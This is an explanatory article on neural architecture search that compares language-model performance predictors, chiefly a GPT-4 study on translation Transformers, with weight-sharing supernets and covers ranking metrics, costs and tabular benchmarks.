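# Language models as proxies in neural architecture search, and what they mean for automating AI research

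## Architecture search, supernets and the idea of a language-model proxy

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automated search for a neural network design that performs well on a given task, often under a limit on the network's size or speed. A network's architecture consists of the number of layers, their widths, the operation each layer performs and the connections between them. The designer fixes these before training. Training then sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside that structure. Two architectures trained identically can differ greatly in accuracy, and engineers have traditionally found good ones by trial and error, which NAS automates.

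Most of the computation in neural architecture search (NAS) goes into finding out how good each candidate is. Researchers have therefore looked for a proxy, a score that takes less computation and stands in for the result of full training. A common choice is the supernet, one large network that contains every candidate and shares its weights with them. A newer idea is to give a general-purpose language model, like those behind ChatGPT, a written description of a candidate and have it predict the score without training the candidate. If such predictions are good, they are also useful outside NAS, since AI researchers face the same problem whenever they decide which of many possible experiments to use their computing time on.

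### The three parts of a search

The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) divides a NAS method into a search space, a search strategy and a performance estimation strategy.

The search space is the set of architectures that the program may choose from. Common spaces contain from a few thousand to more than 10<sup>20</sup> architectures. A small space full of hand-picked decisions is easy to search but unlikely to contain anything new. A large space of primitive building blocks might, but it takes much longer to search. The search strategy determines which candidate to evaluate next. It may draw candidates at random, mutate the best ones so far (evolutionary search), or train a controller to propose them. Performance estimation, or evaluation, supplies the scores that the strategy uses.

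White and colleagues write the whole problem as

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a).$$

Here *a* is an architecture from the search space 𝒜, and the loss ℒ measures error. The right-hand side is an ordinary training run, which finds the best weights *w*\* for one architecture. The left-hand side compares architectures by their error on validation data, which the program holds back from training. Each architecture must be fully trained before it can be compared, so evaluation takes most of the compute.

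Work on NAS goes back to the late 1980s, but it became popular only after a 2017 paper by Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, who used reinforcement learning to find architectures. The systems of that period trained each proposed network from scratch, which took hundreds to thousands of accelerator-days (Gandhi, Xu and colleagues, *LESS*, 2026). *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (Dhanush M and Joseph, 2026) lists search times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The evolutionary search that produced AmoebaNet-B took 3,150 GPU-days, or more than eight years on one GPU. The Neural Architecture Optimization method took 200 GPU-days when it trained candidates separately and 0.3 when they shared weights. With shared weights, the resulting network's error rose from 2.48% to 2.93%, though that network was also only about a quarter of the size.

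Faster hardware has not solved the problem. Dhanush M and Joseph needed 133 hours on a modern A100 processor to train their one chosen image classifier to its best accuracy. Their search's final pool had 3,590 entries, and training all of them for that long would take the same processor over fifty years.

### How a supernet works

A supernet lets researchers compare candidate architectures without training each one separately. *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a supernet with a small search space of 256 candidates. Each candidate is a Transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models. Its width can be 32, 64, 128 or 256 channels, and the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the expansion ratio of the feed-forward blocks can each be 1, 2, 4 or 8. The supernet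 uses the largest value of every setting, and a candidate with 64 channels and two layers consists of the first 64 channels of the supernet's first two layers.

Training then goes round a loop:

1. Draw one of the combinations at random.
2. Extract the matching slice of the shared weights.
3. Run a small batch of patient records through that slice and measure the error.
4. Adjust the weights in the slice to reduce the error, and leave all other weights alone.
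5. Go back to the start and draw again.

After many rounds, every slice has had some training, much of it indirect, because an update for the 64-channel candidate also changes weights that the 128-channel and 256-channel candidates use. To score a candidate, the program extracts its slice again and measures the error on validation data. Before measuring the error, Li and colleagues briefly fine-tune the slice, training it further on the medical prediction they care about.

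The objective behind this loop, as Jeon, Oh and colleagues write it in *Subnet-Aware Dynamic Supernet Training for Neural Architecture Search* (2025), is

$$\mathcal{W}^* = \operatorname{argmin}_{\mathcal{W}} \ \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim \mathcal{A}}\left[\mathcal{L}(\alpha; \mathcal{W}(\alpha))\right].$$

The objective is to find the one set of shared weights 𝒲 that gives the lowest training loss on average over candidates α from the search space, where 𝒲(α) is the part of 𝒲 that α uses. The search then returns the candidate with the lowest validation loss under its inherited weights. All candidates therefore share one compromise set of weights, whereas the formula of White and colleagues gave each architecture its own best weights.

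If pretraining takes time *T*<sub>pre</sub> and fine-tuning takes *T*<sub>ft</sub>, then *N* candidates take *N*(*T*<sub>pre</sub> + *T*<sub>ft</sub>) when trained separately and *T*<sub>pre</sub> + *N T*<sub>ft</sub> with a supernet, which is pretrained only once. In the hospital search, pretraining took about half an hour on one GPU and fine-tuning took a minute or two. Thirty candidates therefore take 59 GPU-minutes with a supernet instead of 900 on one hospital's data, and 90 instead of 960 on another's.

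Supernets exist at the scale of language models too, but training the shared network takes a lot of compute. *Super Apriel* (Ostapenko, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 15-billion-parameter supernet with 48 layers and four options in each layer for how the model combines information across a text, which gives 4<sup>48</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup>, configurations. Its main training phase took about 70,000 hours of H100 processor time. Once the supernet is trained, scoring a configuration takes seconds.

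Some of these methods fit the three-part scheme poorly. In a method such as DARTS, one training run both sets the shared weights and learns which operation to prefer on each connection, so search and evaluation are not separate steps. The supernets described above keep these steps separate because they are trained first and then used to score architectures. Replacing the supernet with a different evaluator, such as a language model, while keeping everything else the same requires this separation.

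### Measuring a predicted order

A search needs to know which candidates are best, and this is a different matter from knowing their accuracies. The obvious measure of a prediction is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between predicted and true values. Rank correlations ignore the values and compare only the order. Kendall's tau does so by looking at every possible pair of candidates:

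$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where *C* is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the right order, *D* is the number it puts in the wrong order, and the denominator is the number of pairs among *n* candidates. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. Spearman's rho has the same range. It replaces each score by its position in the ranking and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of positions, so that a candidate far from its proper place weighs more heavily than one that has slipped a single position.

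Take four architectures with these invented accuracies, in percent:

| Architecture | True accuracy | Prediction | Prediction plus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 90 | 94 |
| B | 93 | 88 | 92 |
| C | 92 | 89 | 93 |
| D | 91 | 85 | 89 |

The prediction orders five of the six pairs correctly and mistakenly puts C ahead of B, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho for the same lists is 0.8. The two measures use different scales, so a rho from one study is not directly comparable with a tau from another.

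The mean absolute error of the prediction is 4.5 points. Adding 4 to every predicted value reduces the error to 1.0 but does not change the order, so C is still ahead of B and tau is still 0.67. A predictor that returns 92.5 for every architecture also has a mean absolute error of 1.0, but it gives no information about which one to choose. Mean absolute error is therefore weak evidence of whether a proxy is useful for search.

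Ties like these need a convention, and *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) distinguishes two. Tau-a is the formula above, and tau-b shrinks the denominator to allow for tied pairs. A more serious limitation is that plain tau counts every pair equally, wherever it falls in the ranking, so it is a poor choice when only the top matters, as *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In the example, the mistake about B and C is harmless because the search returns A anyway. If the prediction had reversed A and B instead, tau would still be 0.67, but the search would return B, which is one point less accurate. The gap between the best available candidate and the one selected is called the regret.

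### Where shared weights go wrong

Dhanush M and Joseph split a supernet's score for an architecture *a* into pieces:

$$\hat{y}(a) = y(a) + b(a) + \xi(a)$$

Here *y* is the true accuracy, *b* is the distortion from sharing weights, and ξ is random noise. If *b* were the same for every architecture, it would act like the constant in the example and would not affect the ranking. In their own search, the five finalists scored about 41% with shared weights and about 91% after separate training. That gap is not a problem in itself, but *b* distorts the ranking because it differs between architectures.

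One reason a candidate's score in a supernet differs from its score when trained alone is that the shared weights are also trained for other candidates. For example, the same filter may sometimes receive its input from the previous block of the network and sometimes from a nearby layer. If the two inputs are quite different, an update that suits the filter to one may make it worse for the other. A candidate's score therefore depends partly on which other candidates have shared its weights during training.

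This pulling on the shared weights also disturbs training. Most training methods smooth out individual steps with momentum, a running average of past gradients (which show how to change the weights to reduce the error). In a supernet, those gradients come from a different candidate at each step. Jeon and colleagues found that they vary greatly, so the running average represents no candidate well and may push the weights in the wrong direction.

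Standard supernet training also puts large candidates at a disadvantage, because they have more weights and need more updates but are treated the same as small ones. Jeon and colleagues looked at pairs of the better architectures in the NAS-Bench-201 benchmark that a standard supernet ranked in the wrong order. The larger architecture was the underrated one in 76% of these pairs, compared with about half expected by chance. Very short training produces a related bias. Gandhi and colleagues found that their uncorrected scores favoured architectures full of skip connections and empty operations, which have no weights to train and so score well early in training.

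Changes to supernet training can fix some of this. Jeon and colleagues let the learning rate, the size of each update, fall more slowly when the sampled candidate was large, and kept separate momentum for groups of similar candidates. On CIFAR-10, the supernet's tau against separately trained networks rose from 0.751 to 0.814, mostly because of the learning-rate change. This means it ordered roughly 91% of pairs correctly, up from 88%. These values are somewhat inflated because the test used 400 architectures spread evenly over the whole range of quality, which left out many near-ties. Even with the improved training, the search returned a network with 93.50% accuracy, while the best in the space had 94.37%.

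### How faithful supernets are in practice

The hospital study contains one of the more careful recent checks of whether a supernet ranks architectures as separate pretraining does. For each of six prediction tasks, Li and colleagues drew 150 architectures and fine-tuned and evaluated each one twice, once starting from the supernet's weights and once after pretraining it separately. They ranked the architectures both ways on two standard measures of predictive accuracy and compared the rankings. The rank correlation (Spearman's rho) was between 0.940 and 0.958 for three tasks that involve predicting many labels at once, such as a patient's future diagnoses or medication. It was about 0.81 for predicting a hospital stay of more than a week and 0.54 to 0.57 for predicting death in hospital. For readmission within three months, it was 0.570 on one measure and 0.412 on the other.

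The same supernet design, on data from the same hospital, can therefore be an almost perfect guide for one question and a mediocre one for another. The test was also fairly easy. Each slice had some training of its own before being scored, and the sample ranged from tiny one-layer models to models eight times as wide and eight times as deep, differences that a proxy should be able to detect. In another small test, on models that estimate what students know, *Breaking Robustness Barriers in Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026) similarly reports tau and rho close to 1 on one of its accuracy measures for 50 random architectures.

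At the end, though, a search has to choose among high-scoring architectures rather than random ones. When Dhanush M and Joseph trained their five finalists separately for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), six of the ten pairs kept their order, three reversed and one had been a tie. Rho was 0.359 and tau-b 0.316. The network the supernet had ranked first came third. Five networks are far too few for a reliable correlation, and Dhanush M and Joseph caution that a shortlist chosen for high scores cannot measure reliability over the whole space. But the finalists' scores lay between 41.22% and 41.32%, and it is hard to see how any noisy proxy could order them reliably.

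Ostapenko and colleagues observed something similar with more data. They ranked 1,000 random configurations by score at successive points in the training of their supernets. Over all configurations the order barely changed, with a rho above 0.98 between early and final rankings. Agreement was lower among the top 5%, with a Kendall's W of 0.88 for the 15-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for a small version, where 1 means that all the rankings agree. This compares a supernet with later versions of itself and not with separately trained models, so it does not directly measure accuracy. But it suggests that a high correlation over a whole search space can hide considerable disagreement about the order of the best configurations.

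An experiment by Gandhi and colleagues shows how that disorder harms a search. They replaced the evolutionary part of their search with purely random proposals, so that it encountered about 700 distinct architectures instead of about 130. The validation accuracy of the best architecture encountered rose from 90.66% to 91.39%, but that of the architecture returned fell from 90.04% to 89.01%, because the shared-weight scores failed to pick out the better networks. In their full method, the rho between the final scores and the true accuracies was only 0.495.

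### Proxies that need no training

Zero-cost proxies avoid the supernet by scoring a network before it is trained, while its weights are still random, usually with one or a few passes of data. *Bi-EZP* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) describes several. One, NASWOT, feeds a batch of images through the network and records which internal units switch on for each image. The score is higher when these patterns differ more from image to image, on the theory that a network that already distinguishes inputs will learn to classify them well. Other proxies multiply each weight by its gradient to estimate how much the weight matters, or check whether gradients agree from one batch to the next.

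Each of these captures a different property of the network, so their rankings often disagree, and a proxy that works in one search space may be weak or misleading in another. *ZeroLM* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for Transformers, many of them do worse than simply counting a network's parameters. The parameter count is therefore a useful baseline for any new proxy to beat, including a language model, because ranking networks by size alone can look impressive in a space where larger networks perform better.

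### Three jobs for a language model

A language model can enter this process at several points, and the literature tends to speak of "LLM-based NAS" for all of them.

A language model can rank candidate architectures by acting as a performance predictor, which takes a description of an architecture and returns its expected score. Conventional predictors start with no prior knowledge. Ostapenko and colleagues, for example, fitted a linear model that assigns a value to each option at each layer, and they had to score many configurations with the supernet to get a good fit. A language model already has whatever it learned from papers, code and tables of results, and a user can add in-context records, meaning past experiments and their outcomes placed in the prompt. It might therefore need only a handful of scored examples, or none. A language model used this way competes directly with a supernet,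 and researchers have tested GPT-4 against one.

A language model can also propose candidate architectures instead of scoring them. The system of Li and colleagues and an earlier one called GENIUS both work this way. In Li and colleagues' system, a language model reads a description of the task, the results so far and some lessons from other hospitals, then proposes a few architectures to try next. A second language model criticises the list. The scores come from fine-tuned slices of the supernet, and a fixed rule uses them to make the final choice. To do better than random draws, the proposing model must have some implicit sense of which architectures are good. But a successful search of this kind does not show whether the model could have ranked the candidates without the measurements, because a model with mediocre judgement may do well if the feedback corrects it often enough.

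A language model can also write the formula that ranks architectures. In Bi-EZP, it writes short Python programs that combine four zero-cost proxies into one score. A numerical optimiser tunes each program's coefficients, and the programs whose rankings best match known accuracies, measured by Kendall's tau on architectures set aside for the purpose, are kept as material for the next round. For its main benchmark the method uses 1,000 architectures of known accuracy, so Lai and colleagues do not call the discovery phase training-free. The language model never judges an individual architecture, and it has no further part in the search once the best program is chosen. That program can then score any number of new candidates from their untrained networks.

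## A head-to-head test of GPT-4 against trained supernets

The most direct comparison between a language model and a supernet is in *LLM Performance Predictors are good initializers for Architecture Search* (2024), which first appeared in October 2023. Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and colleagues had GPT-4 predict how well machine translation networks would perform after full training, and compared its predictions with those of four supernets. GPT-4's predictions were much closer to the true scores, but the supernets ranked the networks somewhat better. The language models in the study are far weaker than those of 2026, so its results are a historical baseline.

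### The prompt and the test

All the candidates were Transformers that translate from English into German or French. Each has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. *HAT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defined the search space, which contains about 10<sup>15</sup> architectures. The encoder always has six layers and the decoder has one to six. The width of the feed-forward blocks and the number of attention heads can vary by layer, and each decoder layer can draw on the last one, two or three encoder layers. The measure of quality was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that rises with the overlap between a network's translations and human ones.

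Jawahar, Yang and colleagues had already trained architectures from this space individually for *Mixture-of-Supernets* (2023), which provided 30 known scores for each of three standard datasets: English–German from 2014 and 2019, and English–French from 2014. For each dataset, the GPT-4 study put ten of the 30 in the prompt as examples and tested GPT-4 on the other 20. It averaged the results over three random seeds.

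The prompt opens by giving GPT-4 the role of "a performance estimator for machine translation task". Five instructions follow. They name the dataset and the measure, give five sample translations, identify the type of network by citing the paper that introduced the Transformer, explain that gigaFLOPs measure the computation needed for one translation, and tell the model to study how architecture, BLEU and gigaFLOPs relate. The prompt then defines the ten settings that describe an architecture and lists the ten trained examples, each with its settings, BLEU score and gigaFLOPs. It ends with the settings of one of the 20 test architectures and the label "BLEU:", which GPT-4 completes with a number.

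The four supernets differ in how they train and share weights. The one from *HAT* trains one random candidate at each step. The second uses "sandwich" sampling, which also trains the largest and smallest candidates at each step. The other two are mixtures of supernets, which hold two sets of shared weights. A small routing network blends the two sets differently for each architecture, layer by layer in one supernet and neuron by neuron in the other, so a small candidate doesn't have to use exactly the same weights as a large one.

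### Closer scores, worse order

Jawahar and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and Mistral-7B, a small model with downloadable weights. The table shows averages over the three datasets, with the parameter count as a baseline.

| Predictor | Mean absolute error (BLEU) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Supernet from *HAT* | 1.21 | 0.74 |
| Supernet with sandwich sampling | 1.08 | 0.77 |
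| Layer-wise mixture of supernets | 1.03 | 0.70 |
| Neuron-wise mixture of supernets | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Parameter count | – | 0.49 |

GPT-4's average error was less than a third of the best supernet's. But a search depends on ranking architectures correctly, and the best supernet ordered about 89% of pairs correctly, compared with about 84% for GPT-4. Twenty architectures make 190 pairs, so the difference is nine or ten pairs. GPT-4 had the lower tau in 11 of the 12 comparisons with a single supernet on a single dataset. The exception was the layer-wise mixture on the 2014 English–German dataset, where the supernet's tau was 0.56 and GPT-4's was 0.65.

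Twenty architectures is a small sample. Two unrelated rankings of 20 items have an average tau of 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The three seeds help less than three independent samples would, because every draw comes from the same 30 architectures and any two test sets share at least ten. *Mixture-of-Supernets* gives an idea of the noise, since Jawahar and colleagues tested the same types of supernet there on 15 random architectures. On English–French, the *HAT* supernet had a tau of 0.63 in that test and 0.79 in the later one. Averages over the three datasets changed by no more than about 0.02. GPT-4 therefore probably did rank architectures less well than most of the supernets, but the results for individual datasets are weak evidence.

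Most of the pairs GPT-4 misordered were close together in the true ranking, though some were as many as eight places apart. The neuron-wise supernet's mistakes followed much the same pattern. Because the 30 architectures were chosen at random, these results don't show how well either predictor orders the very best candidates. The study also does not report regret, so it is unclear how often GPT-4's first choice among the 20 was the best or close to it.

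### What the low error is worth

The supernets' errors were large because they underestimated every architecture's performance on all three datasets. Like adding the constant in the earlier example, underestimating all the architectures by the same amount does not change their ranking.

Figures from *HAT* show how much of a supernet's error a constant can explain. Wang and colleagues compared five English–German networks with inherited weights and after training from scratch. The inherited scores were 24.9, 25.8, 26.3, 26.7 and 26.9, and the trained ones were 25.8, 27.6, 28.1, 28.2 and 28.4. The order is the same, and the trained scores are 1.5 BLEU higher on average. Adding 1.5 to every inherited score reduces the mean absolute error from 1.5 to 0.24. This slightly overstates the corrected supernet's accuracy, since the correction comes from the same five networks. The GPT-4 study could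 easily have run a fair version by using the ten trained examples in GPT-4's prompt to correct each supernet, but it includes no such baseline.

GPT-4's prompt included the scale of the scores. The true scores on each dataset span only three or four BLEU points. If they were spread evenly over three points, always predicting the middle value would give an average error of 0.75. Mistral-7B's average error was also 0.75, better than any supernet's, but its tau was only 0.25, about half that of counting parameters. GPT-4 was clearly doing more than repeating a typical score. Still, the comparison of errors mostly measures whether a predictor had access to the right scale.

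Jawahar and colleagues argue that a low error helps a search. Their main evidence is a case in which a predictor with 38% lower error and 12% lower tau led to an architecture with 4% higher BLEU. These percentages match those for the neuron-wise supernet on English–German in *Mixture-of-Supernets*, where the BLEU scores came from inherited weights. A supernet with better inherited weights will have both a lower error and a higher inherited-weight BLEU, even if it selects the same architecture. When the GPT-4 study trained the selected networks from scratch, the *HAT* supernet's choice scored 27.9 and the neuron-wise supernet's 28.0, so the case gives little support to the idea that error matters separately from how well the predictor ranks architectures.

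### Where the ranking ability came from

To see which parts of the prompt mattered, Jawahar and colleagues started with only the ten examples and added the other parts one at a time. The average error stayed between 0.29 and 0.32. Tau was 0.60 with only the examples, 0.64 with the role and definitions, and then 0.62, 0.66, 0.63, 0.66 and 0.68 as they added the five instructions. They conclude that the sample translations and the explanation of gigaFLOPs were crucial for a good tau. With test sets this small, steps of 0.03 or 0.04 are weak evidence for that, and adding the first or third instruction lowered the average tau. It is safer to conclude that the examples alone gave most of the performance and that the full prompt probably helped somewhat.

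Giving GPT-3.5 more examples made its score predictions more accurate but did little for its ranking of architectures. On English–French, its average error was 2.81 BLEU with one example, 2.28 with three and 0.82 with ten, while tau was 0.55, 0.67 and 0.61. On English–German from 2019, the error fell from 1.72 to 0.72 while tau stayed at 0.56 or 0.57. The ranking must therefore have come mostly from what GPT-3.5 had learned in training. It was not very sophisticated, either, since a simple parameter count reached a tau of 0.51 and 0.54 on these two datasets.

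GPT-4 ranked the networks better than size alone did. Its tau was 0.65 on the 2014 English–German data, against 0.42 for parameter count and 0.43 for FLOPs. Its lead was 0.11 on the 2019 data and more than 0.2 on English–French. This matters because larger networks in this search space don't always perform better. Wang and colleagues found that the largest network, with 71 million parameters, scored 28.1 on English–German, while one with 48 million scored 28.4.

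An appendix also compares GPT-4 with three zero-cost proxies based on gradients, which ranked the architectures backwards. Grad-norm, for example, had tau values of −0.42, −0.42 and −0.52. Reversing its order would have produced a ranking about as good as the one from parameter count, and ten trained examples would probably have been enough to notice that it needed reversing. The study doesn't include an ordinary regression fitted to the same ten examples, so it is hard to tell how much of GPT-4's advantage over parameter count came from its knowledge of neural networks and how much from a simple pattern in the examples.

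That knowledge may also include this search space. *HAT*, its code and the translation datasets were public years before the test, although the 30 scores came from a paper that appeared only in June 2023. Jawahar and colleagues also tried newer data, from a 2023 competition on translation involving Bribri and Chatino, two indigenous languages of the Americas. GPT-4 had a lower error than the three supernets in all three translation directions and a higher tau in two. But its tau values were only 0.29, 0.08 and 0.20, compared with 0.15, 0.16 and 0.09 for the best supernet in each direction. These correlations are all so weak that GPT-4's advantage means little, and neither predictor would be a good guide for a search there.

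GPT-4's answers also varied between runs. Jawahar and colleagues had it score 8,500 random architectures three times each and found an average standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.27 BLEU, which they describe as fairly robust. But this much variation makes it hard to rank similar architectures. If GPT-4's average predictions for two architectures differ by 0.2 BLEU and each prediction has a standard deviation of 0.25, a single prediction for each will put them in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time. Averaging several answers would reduce the noise but take several times as many queries.

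### Distilling GPT-4 into a small regressor

Asking GPT-4 about every candidate in a search was expensive in 2023. It was also slightly slower than using the *HAT* supernet, taking 11.9 seconds for ten predictions compared with 10.5. Jawahar and colleagues therefore used distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. They collected GPT-4's predictions for 3,000 architectures and fitted a small neural network with 486,000 parameters to them. This regressor predicts an architecture's BLEU score from ten numbers that describe it, and makes ten predictions in a hundredth of a second.

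The distilled regressor was almost as accurate as GPT-4, with an average error of 0.31 compared with 0.29, and a tau of 0.69 compared with 0.68. Distilling GPT-3.5 raised tau from 0.56 to 0.68, though the error also rose, from 0.65 to 0.76. Tau probably rose because a smooth function fitted to thousands of noisy answers averages out much of the noise. If so, much of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was in consistency rather than knowledge. The regressor's inputs include only averages over layers, such as the mean feed-forward width, so it cannot distinguish a network with wide early layers from one with wide late layers. Since it ranked networks as well as GPT-4 did, GPT-4's useful judgements were probably about overall dimensions too.

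Distillation cuts the estimated fees for a hypothetical project from $1,800 to $30. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in August 2023. Jawahar and colleagues assume that a prompt uses a third of that many tokens, so it costs one cent. A search scores about 3,000 candidates and so costs about $30. Their hypothetical project covers three kinds of limit, such as speed or memory, with five values for each, on four types of hardware. That requires 60 searches, which would cost $1,800 in total. With distillation, the project needs only 3,000 paid predictions, because all 60 searches reuse the same regressor.

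The assumed prompt length looks much too short. In the printed template, each trained example takes roughly 200 tokens, so ten examples need about 2,000 and the whole prompt perhaps 3,000. At that length, the two figures would be about $16,000 and $270. The ratio would still be 60 to 1, because it comes entirely from reuse.

### The hybrid search

The distilled regressor then took over part of an architecture search. The underlying method is the evolutionary search from *HAT*, which looks for the best network that can translate a sentence within a time limit, such as 100 milliseconds on a particular processor. It works like this:

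1. Draw 125 random architectures as the starting population.
2. Score the population and keep the best 25 as parents.
3. Make 50 new architectures by randomly changing settings of existing ones, and 50 more by combining pairs.
4. Discard any new architecture that a separate speed predictor expects to exceed the time limit, and make replacements.
5. Combine the parents and the new architectures into the next population, and return to step 2.
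6. After 30 rounds, take the top architecture and train it from scratch.

The hybrid version changes only the scores in step 2. The distilled regressor supplies them for the first 15 rounds and the supernet for the last 15. Jawahar and colleagues also tried other divisions, with these results for English–German from 2014 and a limit of 100 milliseconds:

| Rounds scored by the distilled regressor | BLEU after full training | Search hours |
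|---|---|---|
| None (supernet only) | 27.9 | 1.09 |
| 1–5 | 27.4 | 0.97 |
| 1–15 | 27.9 | 0.56 |
| 1–25 | 27.7 | 0.23 |
| 16–30 | 27.6 | 0.75 |
| All 30 | 27.5 | 0.04 |

Replacing the supernet in every round cut the search to a couple of minutes but lowered the BLEU score by 0.4. Replacing it only in the first half of the rounds cut the search time by about half and matched the original score. On English–French, this second approach also took about half as long under three different time limits, with BLEU differences of −0.1, +0.1 and +0.5. On the 2019 English–German data, it scored 0.3 BLEU lower.

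Jawahar and colleagues explain this by saying that a predictor with low error is useful early in a search and one with a high tau is useful later. Low error cannot be what helps early in this algorithm, because step 2 uses only the order of the scores. More plausibly, a rough ranking is good enough while the population is still varied. Later, most of the candidates are good, and small regressors tend to be poor at telling good networks apart. *CoLLM-NAS* (2025) reports that a small regressor trained on a supernet's measurements of 16,000 image classifiers had an average tau of 0.44 among 15 of the best architectures.

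But the results do not fit that account well either. The search that used the regressor for only five rounds did worst, even though it then had 25 rounds of supernet scores to correct any early mistakes. The table gives one result per division, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Three repetitions of the half-and-half search on English–French gave almost identical BLEU scores, which suggests that chance is not a large factor, but nobody repeated the other divisions.

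Another of the study's controls makes GPT-4's contribution look smaller. Jawahar and colleagues tried a faster search with a regressor distilled from the supernet instead of GPT-4. It reached 27.8 BLEU in 0.58 hours, compared with 27.9 in 0.56 hours for the GPT-4 version. The GPT-4 version still has an advantage because it found a faster network, at 100 milliseconds against 112. But the time saved in the search seems to come mainly from using a tiny regressor, whichever model it is distilled from. Stopping the ordinary supernet search after 15 rounds gave 27.4 BLEU in 0.65 hours.

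### Counting the whole cost

The search hours cover only the 30 rounds of search and leave out the training of the supernet. In *Mixture-of-Supernets*, Jawahar and colleagues report that the *HAT* method on English–German, for three time limits combined, took 248 hours on one V100 processor to train the supernet, 3.7 hours to search and 256 hours to train the selected networks further. The search was less than 1% of the total. The hybrid method halves the search time but still needs the supernet, so on the 100-millisecond search it saves about half an hour out of several hundred hours.

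Full replacement avoids the supernet but requires training the ten examples in the prompt. *Mixture-of-Supernets* reports that 33,000 training steps took about 64 hours for networks of this kind. At that rate, training each example for 40,000 steps would take about 78 hours, and all ten would take about 775. The following rough compute estimates are for one English–German search, in V100 hours. They exclude GPT-4 fees and the final training of the selected network, which every method needs.

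| | Supernet only | Half replaced | Fully replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernet training | 248 | 248 | 0 |
| Ten trained examples | 0 | 775 | 775 |
| Search | 1.09 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Total | about 249 | about 1,024 | about 775 |
| Resulting BLEU | 27.9 | 27.9 | 27.5 |

Starting from nothing, the GPT-4 predictor took about three times as many hours as the supernet it replaced, and the hybrid took about four times as many. Running many searches does not change this, because a project can reuse a supernet for other time limits and hardware, just as it can reuse the examples. With 60 searches at about an hour each, the supernet's total would be roughly 310 hours, still well below 775.

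A company that has trained translation networks for years will already have the ten results, and could rank thousands of new designs for a few hundred dollars at 2023 prices. Fewer examples might also be enough, since GPT-3.5 ranked about as well on the 2019 data with one example as with ten, and one example costs about a third as much as a supernet. Jawahar and colleagues did not report the same test for GPT-4. They also did not try using examples from one dataset to predict scores on another, which would be the obvious way to avoid training new networks.

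### No repetition with newer models

No published study appears to have repeated this comparison with language models from 2025 or 2026. The original covers only one family of architectures and one kind of task. Jawahar and colleagues list image models, speech recognition and other types of network as future work.

Later research has mostly used language models for other tasks. The overview in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) includes systems that use them to propose or modify architectures, remove weak candidates or invent new zero-cost proxies. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) uses newer models, including Qwen3.6, to propose designs.

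The closest later evidence comes from *LM-Searcher* (2025), which trains language models specifically for architecture search and represents each architecture as a string of numbers. Larger models gave better results. The search became much worse when the researchers randomly reassigned the scores of the past architectures in the prompt, so the models were using those scores. The GPT-4 study did not include this test.

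In the 2023 test, tau rose from 0.56 with GPT-3.5 to 0.68 with GPT-4, so a current model might well reach the best supernet's 0.78. But distilled GPT-3.5 also reached 0.68, which suggests that some of GPT-4's gain came from more consistent answers. Gains of that kind would end once the answers were consistent.

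## Ranking tests on benchmarks of already trained architectures

The GPT-4 study had only 30 true scores per dataset because each one took days of processor time. For a tabular benchmark, a research group trains every architecture in a small search space once and publishes the results as a table, so anyone can test a predictor without training the architectures again. Language models trained or adapted for ranking do fairly well on these benchmarks, but much simpler methods often do as well or better, even when given the true accuracies of fewer architectures.

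### How a tabular benchmark works

NAS-Bench-201 is one of the most widely used benchmarks. Its architectures all repeat one small block, called a cell, inside the same outer network. A cell has six connections, and each carries one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection that copies its input, or "zeroize", which blocks the connection. That makes 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, architectures. The benchmark lists each one's accuracy on CIFAR-10, the harder CIFAR-100, and ImageNet16-120, a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection.

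Because researchers look up each result instead of training the architecture, they can repeat an experiment many times and reproduce it exactly. In *ZAPS*, Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun (2026) used 200 random seeds for each search method they compared, and one run of their own method took about five seconds on an ordinary processor. NAS-Bench-101 is larger, with 423,624 architectures whose cells also differ in how their parts connect. Another collection, Network Design Spaces (NDS), has results for networks from several bigger search spaces.

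NAS-Bench-201 has the drawback of being small and easy. In the tests by Touayouch and colleagues, random search with 200 lookups came within 0.66% of the best CIFAR-10 accuracy on average, so the accuracy of the final architecture is a poor measure of a search method. They describe the benchmark as close to saturated. Some entries are also functionally equivalent. If zeroize blocks the only connection into a point in the cell, it makes no difference whether the connections out of that point copy, pool or block their input. If a predictor is trained on randomly chosen entries, its test set can therefore contain exact equivalents of them.

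### Choosing from a pool of digit strings

*LM-Searcher* writes each architecture as a string of digits, where each digit stands for one design choice. On NAS-Bench-201, "333123" gives the operations on the six connections. The format includes no description of what the operations do, so it works for image classifiers, translation networks and speech recognisers alike.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight language model, on 228,000 examples, mostly from NAS-Bench-101 and a benchmark for the DARTS search space. They made each example as follows:

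1. Remove each connection and each option from the search space with a probability of 50%, which leaves a smaller space.
2. Draw 100 to 200 architectures from it.
3. Show some of them with their accuracies, as a history, and others without, as candidates.
4. Set the candidate with the highest accuracy as the correct answer.

During a search, the model gets the results so far and ten random new strings, and picks one to evaluate next. It doesn't have to predict a number, but it can't choose anything better than the best of those ten.

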